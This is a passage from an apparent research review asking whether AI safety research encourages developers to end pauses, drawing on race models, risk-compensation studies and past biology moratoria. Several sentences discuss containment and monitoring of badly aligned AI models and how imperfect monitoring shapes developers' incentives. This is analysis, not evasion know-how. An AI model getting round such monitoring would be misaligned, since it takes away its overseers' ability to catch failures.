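In the worked example, q is a given number. Economists and political scientists have built models in which companies or countries decide whether to hold back based on what they stand to gain or lose.

In some of these models, developers never hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes rivals who deploy a dangerous AI early, no matter how large the possible catastrophe. A catastrophe would harm everyone, whoever caused it, so a developer cannot escape the danger by letting a rival go first. If AI companies behave this way, q is close to zero and they have no restraint for safety research to remove.

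Companies could still respond to safer technology by going faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the benefit this would cancel. In its model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Developing more capable AI sooner improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three. Each company considers only its own share of that loss, so it goes faster than the three would if they decided together.

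In Gan's model, the companies start out spending half their computing power on capability research and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and they didn't speed up, the risk would fall to 63%. But they do speed up, spending 61% of their computing power on capabilities, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

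Gan also models a case in which every company uses 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%. The companies put all the rest into capabilities and leave nothing for customers, yet the risk still falls from 75% to about 54%. If they also accepted a common limit on capability research, chosen to maximise their joint profits, the risk would be about 4%. In this model, safety research is well worth doing, but limiting capability research reduces the risk far more.

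These results apply to a race that is already under way. Each company chooses one rate of research and keeps it throughout, so the model does not include a pause that a safety result could end. The percentages also depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not a forecast.

Outsiders might also try to improve safety by giving resources to a careful company. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this with companies that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance helps a company win, but can make its system harder to keep safe. In their model, subsidies make computing power cheaper, and a company can spend the savings on safety or performance.

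Cheaper computing for everyone can make a disaster more likely. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by more than 1%, a company that doubles the computing power it uses for both becomes more likely to cause a disaster. The added risk from higher performance outweighs the benefit of the extra safety work, much as greater exposure can outweigh a lower risk per unit of exposure.

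A small subsidy for a single company can also reduce safety. A very large one increases it, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a company only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often makes matters worse, while subsidising a much more worried one typically helps. They checked these claims by computing the outcomes for many combinations of assumptions, but did not prove them. The findings are a reason for caution about general support for a careful company, but apply less to grants that can be spent only on safety research.

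### Rivals that danger holds back

Safety improvements can do more harm when fear of a disaster stops people from using a technology. The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows this with a model of two countries competing over a new military technology. Each country gradually learns more about the technology. In every period, a country can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both countries. Each country has a good reason to wait, because one that masters the technology completely can use it without risk.

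In one of their examples, losing the contest is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one country is ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both countries deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the country that is behind can wait. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and if the other country catches up, both use the weaker and safer version. So if researchers cut that risk from just above 17% to just below, the country that is behind stops waiting, and a disaster becomes more likely overall.

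Like the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe, this result does not require anyone to misjudge the danger. Both countries know the risks exactly, but neither counts the harm that a disaster would do to the other. Better information would therefore not prevent the result, which makes it more worrying in that respect than the worked example.

The effect of safety research on the total risk depends on how hostile the countries are to each other. If they badly want to defeat each other, they may already be using their most dangerous technology, and making it safer reduces the risk. If they are less hostile, they are more likely to be holding that technology back, and a small safety improvement can tempt them to use it. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a safety result until it makes a powerful technology much safer, or work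 on the safety of a weaker version that countries could use instead. In their model, hostility itself never lowers the overall risk and often raises it.

Falling behind can also lead a country to deploy its technology before it understands the dangers, if the country is hostile enough and the technology has a reasonable chance of working. The country may become more careful if it catches up. In a laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

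Related work by some of the same researchers is more reassuring. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which a safety breakthrough lets companies build equally capable systems at lower risk. Companies can keep the extra safety or give some of it up for better performance, and competition pushes them towards performance. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that this can cancel the whole safety gain. But for the breakthrough to make things worse, it would have to apply at every level of performance, and a particular formula would have to decide who wins. The group considers this combination "highly unlikely to apply in practice". As in the model of the two countries, safety research helps most when companies are already reckless, because they have pushed performance about as far as they can and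 have little opportunity to give up safety for more of it.

The two models differ partly because they allow different choices. In the app, companies can move gradually along a curve, giving up a little safety for a little more performance. The two countries have only a few options, including not deploying at all, so a slight fall in danger can move them from waiting to deploying. Ending a pause is also a single large step, so the two-country model is the closer comparison for a company deciding whether to resume training. The thresholds of 17% and 20% come from numbers that Stafford and colleagues chose for illustration, so they aren't estimates for AI.

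### Raising the safe level or reducing the danger above it

Different kinds of safety progress can have opposite effects on whether rivals hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to one. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster could permanently end the profits of both.

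A company's profits grow at rate a as its own AI becomes more capable, and shrink at rate b as its rival's does. In the simplest version, the danger per unit of time, h, is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the companies start level at the threshold, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If h is less than (1 − g)(a − b), they race, and cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- If h is between that figure and (1 − g)a, either racing or pacing can last, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
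- If h is greater than (1 − g)a, pacing can last but unconditional racing cannot.

Suppose a = 2, b = 1 and h = 0.3. If the safety threshold rises at half the companies' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the companies race. If it rises at nine-tenths of their top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the companies can keep pace with the threshold at no risk. Faster safety progress encourages restraint here because a company that stays within the safe level gives up little growth.

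Suppose the threshold still rises at nine-tenths of top speed, but researchers find a way to make systems above it less dangerous, cutting h from 0.3 to 0.05. The new h is below the lower cutoff, so the companies race again. They faced no risk before and now face a small but permanent one, so if the race goes on forever, a disaster will eventually happen.

Alignment methods that work on more capable systems would raise the threshold. Containment or monitoring that catches only some of an unsafe system's failures is more like a cut in h, though good enough monitoring might also raise the threshold by making a more capable system safe to use. In the model, safety also improves at the same speed whatever the companies do, whereas real companies decide how much safety research to fund. The distinction still matters for a company considering a restart, because evidence that its next system is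 safe gives it a reason to build that system, while evidence that an unsafe system would do less damage may only make it more willing to take the risk.

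## Do people and governments take more risks once they feel protected?

Economists and doctors have looked for risk compensation since the 1970s, mostly among drivers and patients. They have usually found too little of it to cancel the safety gain, and often none.

### Drivers and seat belts

The economist Sam Peltzman started the argument in 1975 with *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. American rules introduced in 1966 required cars to have seat belts and other safety devices, and engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman made his own estimate of deaths without the rules and found that the actual number was no lower. The data suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had increased. Peltzman argued that drivers felt safer and so drove more recklessly. He was most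 confident in his conclusion that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes.

Critics reworked the analysis to separate cars from motorcycles and found that the rules had reduced deaths, with no sign of riskier driving. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the benefits of the devices far outweighed it. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and said that if an undergraduate handed it in today, he would ask them to redo it. He still defends the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the effect.

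Seat-belt laws offered a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used data from all fifty states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997. They looked at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a driver's belt cannot protect. If belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die as belt use rises. A simple comparison shows this pattern, but people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that resulted from new laws.

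They found that a 1% rise in belt use cut deaths among car occupants by about 0.13% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside the cars. The second estimate is imprecise, but even at the unfavourable end of its margin of error, a 1% rise in belt use would cause about ten more deaths outside cars each year while saving about 45 occupants.

In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, deaths outside cars rose by about 9% under laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, which suggests riskier driving. The effect disappeared in another version, and they could not explain it. Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the work with data up to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022). They found that these stricter laws cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and the rise in deaths outside cars was no longer statistically significant.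 However, when they gave populous states more weight, most versions of the analysis showed more deaths outside cars after states tightened an existing law. Some drivers may therefore have become less careful, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

Insurance may have a stronger effect. *Navigating the 'moral hazard' argument in synthetic biology's application*, a biotechnology review, cites an estimate that traffic deaths rise by 2% for each percentage-point increase in the share of drivers who are insured. The link is strongest under no-fault insurance, where a driver who causes an accident is less likely to be sued. This is moral hazard in the strict sense, since insurers pay part of the cost of accidents.

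### Vaccines and HIV drugs

The human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and can cause cervical cancer. When countries began vaccinating girls against it, some people feared that the girls would take more sexual risks. *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes* (Henschke, Bergman et al., 2025) reviewed six studies of this, covering about 470,000 women and girls. None linked vaccination to more sexually transmitted infections, which the researchers used as a measure of sexual activity. Henschke and colleagues rated this evidence as moderately certain. They also found that vaccination by age 16 reduced the risk of cervical cancer by 80%. Girls would have had to increase their exposure to the virus about fivefold to cancel that reduction.

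Questionnaire results are more mixed. *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* describes a survey of 2,989 girls, about half of whom were still responding two years later. Vaccinated girls were slightly more likely to be sexually active and less likely to use condoms with a steady partner, but they reported slightly fewer partners. They were also more likely to drink alcohol, so the girls who chose vaccination may have differed from the others before they were vaccinated.

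Cause and effect are also hard to separate in studies of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug treatment that prevents HIV but not other sexually transmitted infections. In *Questioning risk compensation*, von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) followed 1,326 PrEP users in the Copenhagen area, nearly all of them men who have sex with men. Their rate of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis more than doubled after they started the drug. Much of this increase came from more frequent testing, and the estimated increase was 35% after adjusting for testing and age. But infections had begun to rise 10 to 20 weeks before people started PrEP, which suggests that many sought protection because they were already taking more risks. A company might similarly invest in safety research because it already plans to build something more dangerous, and an outsider could easily think the research led to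 the plan.

The timing does not establish whether PrEP led people to take more risks. When von Schreeb and colleagues left out the six months before each person started PrEP, the adjusted increase was 91%. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a recent infection was one of the reasons doctors prescribed the drug.

People can also take more risks without suffering more harm. *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* describes young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles who had sex without condoms with about 2.5 more partners every six months while on PrEP. Their rates of gonorrhoea and chlamydia did not rise, perhaps because they also got tested more often.

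The health study most relevant to companies involved sex workers in Dakar, Senegal, who could charge more for sex without a condom. In *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 500 women to an immediate or later PrEP referral. Immediate referral increased use of the drug by about 35 percentage points. Women in that group were also 11 points more likely to say they had used condoms with all of their last three clients, the opposite of risk compensation. But the analysis included only 308 women, relied on self-reports and covered only three to eight months. Toh and colleagues note that recent studies of men who have sex with men show more risk compensation than early ones, possibly because more people now know that PrEP works. A short trial of a new protection may therefore miss changes that come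 once people trust it.

### Climate engineering and the objection to research

In climate policy, critics have made the same objection to research itself. They fear that the prospect of carbon dioxide removal or solar geoengineering will weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that society will then depend on a technology that may not work well enough. Carbon dioxide removal takes the gas out of the air. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight away, for example by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. It would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so problems such as ocean acidification would continue.

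Harvard scientists faced this objection when they planned a small outdoor solar geoengineering experiment with the Swedish Space Corporation. According to *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, nobody thought the experiment posed an environmental risk. Opponents still wanted to stop it because they expected even safe research to lead towards deployment and distract the public and politicians from cutting emissions. The article argues that blocking research increases the risks of both climate change and solar geoengineering.

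The critics' argument can hold even if the results are accurate, as in the dispute over AI safety research. One reply is that research can expose a technology's flaws and so prevent false hope. That is a good answer when the results are disappointing, but the critics fear encouraging results.

Several experiments have tested whether learning about geoengineering makes people less willing to support emission cuts. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,284 American participants. Some read about solar geoengineering, while others read about climate change in general or an unrelated topic. The participants could then donate money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities and follow links to climate petitions. They also stated their views on a carbon tax and their plans to reduce their own emissions. The information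 about geoengineering made no significant difference, and further tests gave evidence against any meaningfully large effect.

Merk and Wagner ran a much larger experiment on Facebook, with about 340,000 people, to test whether messages about solar geoengineering or carbon removal changed support for a large American environmental charity. They found that these messages had little or no effect in either direction compared with ordinary climate messages, except when they used extreme framings or messengers.

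Learning about geoengineering can also make people more worried about global warming. In April 2024, researchers surveyed 2,509 Americans and gave some of them a balanced description of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The description did not significantly change average support for emission cuts. But people who read only this description became more concerned about global warming, perhaps because they inferred that scientists would consider something so drastic only if the problem were serious. In Germany, similar information made people willing to pay more to offset carbon emissions.

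*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* reports an even more encouraging result from a group game. Players decided how much to invest in cutting emissions and, in some versions, whether to deploy geoengineering. On average, they invested more in cutting emissions when geoengineering was available. This is some of the better evidence against the objection because the players made decisions as a group and didn't just give opinions.

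Other results support the critics. In at least one American experiment, information about carbon removal appeared to reduce support for emission cuts by making climate change seem less threatening. The wording also matters. *Navigating Plan C*, from SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight, cites a study in which people became less supportive of emission cuts after reading that geoengineering was a "great solution" and that little else was needed. A neutral description that mentioned the risks and presented geoengineering as an addition to emission cuts had no such effect. A company that announces it has "solved" a safety problem might therefore cause more complacency than one that reports the same result with its limits.

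### Governments and firms

These experiments mostly measure the opinions and small choices of people who have just read a short text. SRM360 points out that we can learn little from individual attitudes about how corporations, industry groups or governments would behave. An oil company, for example, has much more to gain from weaker climate policy than a typical survey participant does. Its managers could also use geoengineering as an argument against regulation without believing in it.

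*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) uses an economic model to study how geoengineering might affect energy markets and innovation. In the model, geoengineering lowers the tax on carbon, which at first helps fossil-fuel producers. If the cooling is certain to continue, geoengineering also reduces research into clean energy and carbon removal. Successful carbon removal can also encourage new emissions by lowering the price of carbon.

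In the climate model, research into carbon removal recovers if the cooling might suddenly stop and let the postponed warming return, because removing the carbon is the only way to end the dependence on geoengineering. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that relies on monitoring to contain a badly aligned model. Its leaders have less reason to fix the model if they expect the monitoring to work indefinitely than if they expect it to fail. But the climate model shows only what could happen under its assumptions, not what governments or firms have done.

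Experts disagree about how solar geoengineering would affect progress on emission cuts. SRM360 informally asked 29 specialists in November 2025 for its *Emissions survey*. Some expected delays, and others expected faster progress. The sample is small and consists of people already involved in the field, so it is a poor guide to which answer is right.

There is some evidence from politics that organised groups take more risks when they expect protection. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument* cites studies suggesting that humanitarian interventions lead rebel groups to expect foreign help in future and adopt riskier strategies, so that more people die overall. Rebel groups differ from AI companies, but the example is a reason not to assume that organisations respond to protection as drivers do.

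### A laboratory AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment closer to the AI case, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them up and asked each to act as a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

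Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback, in which a player lost everything earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the full maximum, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half.

Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that players would be more careful at 90%. A separate test of the players' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

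When the maximum risk was only 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This looks like risk compensation, but the researchers added this group later and recruited a much larger share of it from South Africa, so the comparison was not properly randomised. The difference was also not statistically significant once they accounted for the players' backgrounds.

Even if the difference is real, it offsets little of the safety gain. A winner who chose Unsafe as often as the average player would face a setback risk of about 33% in the 60% group and 6.4% in the 10% group. If players in the 10% group had been as careful as those in the 60% group, the risk would have been 5.6%. Their extra risk-taking added less than one percentage point to a risk that would otherwise have fallen by almost 28 points.

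The finding in the title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is less certain than it sounds. The researchers looked for it only after their original predictions failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being further behind, if anything, lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

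The rival's behaviour was more clearly linked to players' choices. In a simpler version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it. This is a correlation, because earlier events in the race also influenced each choice. But if AI companies behave similarly, a rival's decision to restart training could do more to end a pause than a reassuring safety result.

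### From individuals to AI companies and states

The studies of drivers and patients give good reason to doubt that people always cancel out a safety gain by taking more risks. They are weaker evidence about ending a pause in AI development, because most of them measure gradual changes across large groups, and ending a pause is a single large step. A survey of thousands might find no average change even if a few people changed their minds completely, and in a company those few could be the ones who make the decision.

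The insurance evidence may in one respect be a better guide than the seat-belt evidence, because AI companies would bear only part of the harm they caused, whereas drivers who overestimate how well their seat belts protect them may also die in the crash. The AI-race experiment does not address harm to others, because a setback affected only the player who had taken the risk.

The size of the potential gain may matter too. The women in Dakar could earn more by taking risks and did not appear to do so, but the trial was small and they would have borne much of the harm themselves. The players in the AI race were competing for a £2 prize. An AI company may stand to gain billions from going ahead, and a government may believe its national security is at stake. None of these experiments tested how a company or government with so much to gain would respond to good news about safety.

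*Navigating the 'moral hazard' argument in synthetic biology's application* suggests two ways to learn more before releasing a new technology. Researchers could survey the people who could exploit it, ideally in ways that reveal what they would really do, or study how organisations responded to earlier technologies that were expected to reduce a danger.

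## What part did safety research play in ending biology's research pauses?

Biologists have several times decided whether to go ahead with work that they or their governments had held back as too dangerous. These cases are closer to the AI case than the behaviour of drivers or patients is, because institutions with money and reputations at stake made the decisions. Scientists put off some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and the US government stopped funding certain virus experiments in 2014. Nobody formally paused the editing of human embryos to produce children, but most scientists agreed not to do it, though one went ahead in 2018.

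In each case, the safety research was more than a rationalisation only if worse results would have changed the decision.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They put the combined, or recombinant, DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria. If bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes or new antibiotic-resistance genes escaped from a laboratory, those genes might spread among people.

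Researchers in the field proposed the pause. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already given up an experiment that would have put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria. Time's *Doomsday* reports that he was shocked to learn that other scientists were requesting materials to do the same. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but everyone observed the moratorium.

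Berg and colleagues acknowledged that they were worried about potential rather than demonstrated risks. Under their letter, the pause could end once researchers had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods of stopping the new molecules from spreading. The second condition did not require anyone to find out how dangerous the molecules were. Near the end of the letter, they set an even looser test, asking scientists to wait until there had been "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution" of the open questions.

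In February 1975, about 150 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the pause should end. They still knew little about the hazards. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, nothing was known about whether bacteria carrying DNA from animals or plants could infect higher organisms, and little was known even about how well ordinary laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world.

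The participants nevertheless agreed that most of the work should proceed, with containment to match the estimated risk. For the safest experiments, researchers only had to wear a laboratory coat, disinfect contaminated materials and not eat at the bench. Moderate-risk experiments needed gloves, safety cabinets and negative air pressure, which keeps air from flowing out of the room. The riskiest permitted work needed air locks and showers. Participants put off a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

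Moderate-risk and high-risk work also required bacteria and DNA carriers that could barely multiply outside the laboratory, and these were not yet available. According to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*, the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed at Asilomar a strain of *E. coli* that would self-destruct if it escaped, and volunteered to engineer it. The resulting strain, χ1776, could not build its cell wall without a chemical that is scarce in the human gut, so its cells burst when they started to grow there.

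The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had to certify such strains before anyone could rely on them. A later edition of its rules, NIH's *Appendix I*, sets a limit for systems that use a bacterial virus to carry the DNA. No more than one virus particle in 100 million may maintain a cloned fragment under conditions that imitate the natural environment.

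The prospect of safer bacteria helped scientists at Asilomar agree to end the general pause, but under the Asilomar rules, experiments that needed those bacteria had to wait until they were available. If Curtiss and others had failed to develop them, those experiments would have stayed on hold.

In June 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines based on the same principles. They bound NIH-funded researchers but not private companies. That summer, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months. A board of local residents heard from both sides and concluded in early 1977 that the work could go ahead with some extra precautions. Their approval is more reassuring than the vote at Asilomar because they had no research of their own to protect.

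Much of the evidence about the hazards came only after the work had resumed. Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus. Curtiss, who had built the weakened strain, also came to regard genetic engineering with K-12 as harmless and called for looser containment rules, according to the National Library of Medicine.

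NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially in 1979. The findings of the late 1970s mattered because NIH could hardly have loosened the rules if K-12 had turned out to spread easily. Most work with K-12 is now exempt, according to UC San Diego's *Escherichia coli Strains and NIH Guidelines*. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards but reduce red tape for low-risk research.

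There is a good case that the resumption was justified. Researchers began with strict rules, postponed the most worrying experiments and relaxed the rules as they learned more. No known epidemic has resulted from recombinant *E. coli*, but this is weaker evidence for the decision than the procedure is, because the researchers admitted to knowing so little about the hazards that they could have been lucky.

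Critics object mainly to who made the decision and how narrowly they framed it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Some of these scientists had a good deal to gain. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who both signed Berg's letter, had developed a key method of making recombinant DNA, and their universities applied to patent it in November 1974, during the pause. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The organisers of Asilomar concentrated on accidents and kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda.

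The scientists' self-interest does not seem to have made the containment rules too weak. If anything, the rules were stricter than necessary. The narrow agenda is a more serious problem. In Wei Dai's terms, escape from a laboratory was a legible problem, and containment largely dealt with it. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building a secret programme to apply the new genetics to weapons, which safer laboratories in America did nothing to prevent. But a longer pause in the West would probably not have stopped that programme either, so it is hard to argue that ending the pause made this danger worse.

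### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is uncontroversial, but some experiments make viruses more contagious or deadlier. In 2011, two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. Influenza researchers voluntarily suspended such work in 2012 and ended the suspension the next year. In summer 2014, a series of safety failures at US government laboratories revived concern about this research, although none involved gain-of-function experiments.

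On October 17, 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The pause affected 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The government meant the pause to last while it worked out a policy, so officials were already thinking about the terms for resuming funding.

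NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits. The contract was worth $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon estimated the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that a resulting outbreak would escape local control, and the harm it would then do. It multiplied these three estimates to get the risk, and compared altered viruses with natural ones.

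Casagrande (2016) presented the results to the government's biosecurity advisers in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. The analysis found that an altered flu virus would be riskier than any known natural strain if it spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected. Any other combination of traits would carry less risk than the natural 1918 flu virus, but that virus killed tens of millions of people, so a less risky one could still be very dangerous.

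Casagrande also found that further flu research posed little risk of giving attackers useful information, because scientists had already published most of the methods. Counting only the added risk was fair, since nobody could withdraw those papers, but it meant that earlier risk-taking made later experiments look safer. Theft was a larger concern, because if someone secretly infected a member of the public even once in 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from laboratory accidents.

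NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, which was the most important question, but Gryphon could only estimate how much riskier one kind of work was than another. Such a comparison may show that an altered virus is ten times as risky as a natural one, but not whether either is safe enough to study. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, explain that most plausible accidents begin with human error, and that almost nobody had measured how often laboratory workers make mistakes. The only direct measurements they found came from a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota, so they had to borrow most of their error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

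Outsiders had little time to check Gryphon Scientific's report. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complained of having less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, and so examined only the chapter on accidents.

The government's advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, used the assessment to prepare their advice. The board's draft *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (May 2016) found that only a small subset of the research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight, and that existing rules did not cover all of that subset. The board's working group also thought some experiments should not take place because their benefits could not justify their risks. It recommended an extra review before the government funded the riskiest projects.

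The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted such a review in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), the new framework covered research expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Gryphon had singled out nearly the same combination, so its assessment probably helped determine which experiments got extra scrutiny.

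It is much less clear that the assessment determined whether research resumed. Ritterson and Casagrande had urged the government to start a national database of laboratory accidents and near misses, and its advisers agreed. But White House guidance in January 2017 left out the proposal, and the pause ended without the missing data. IFLScience reports that Francis Collins, then NIH's director, expressed confidence in the "thoughtful review process". The government therefore justified restarting by pointing to a new procedure rather than a finding that the work was safe enough. Nobody had settled what level of risk would be acceptable, so it is hard to say what result could have kept the pause in place.

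The procedure had some effect. HHS describes three projects that went through it. The pause had halted the gain-of-function work in two of them. Reviewers accepted both with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, and the money became available in 2019. In the third, reviewers accepted only part of the riskiest work, and the funding agency decided to pay for safer alternatives instead.

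Some researchers still wanted tighter oversight. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected in 2019 that HHS had approved the two bird-flu projects without publishing the reviews. The funding agency also decided which proposals to send to HHS. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found that the framework did not properly explain when research was "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pathogen. An agency could avoid the review by reading that phrase narrowly, so the small number of projects reviewed is weak evidence of how much dangerous work was going on.

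The White House announced broader rules in 2024, but in May 2025 President Donald Trump replaced this approach with a new halt. He ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and to suspend work that might qualify. The agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently banned federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and is intended or likely to have any of seven results. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating one that is extinct. If a project might fall under the ban but probably does not, researchers must explain how they will keep it from doing so, and an outside body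 reviews the plan. Existing suspensions remain until this system is in place.

The new policy leaves less room for safety work to justify a dangerous experiment. Under the 2017 framework, reviewers could let researchers create an enhanced pathogen if the precautions were good enough and the benefits justified the risks. The U.S. Government now specifies that a risk mitigation plan is for preventing dangerous gain-of-function research and cannot be used to permit it. But under a footnote, officials must weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so they may still reason that benefits justify the risks when they decide what counts as dangerous.

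Scientists have mixed views of the policy. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Huxiu reports that Lipsitch thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than prohibit useful research (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

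The policy contains no new estimate of the risk of laboratory accidents. The long dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory had made this research much harder to defend politically. Better measurements might have supported either the 2017 decision or the 2026 one, but the government made both without them.

### Heritable genome editing

Editing an early embryo can change a person's eggs or sperm as well as the rest of the body, so later generations may inherit the changes. In 2015, after the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made this much easier, the organisers of an international summit wrote that it would be irresponsible to use it to create a child until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. Many countries prohibited the practice by law, but there was no worldwide ban.

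In February 2017, a committee of the US National Academies published *Human Genome Editing*. The committee, led by the legal scholar Alta Charo and the biologist Richard Hynes, concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable after much more research, under strict conditions. Among other things:

- There must be no reasonable alternative.
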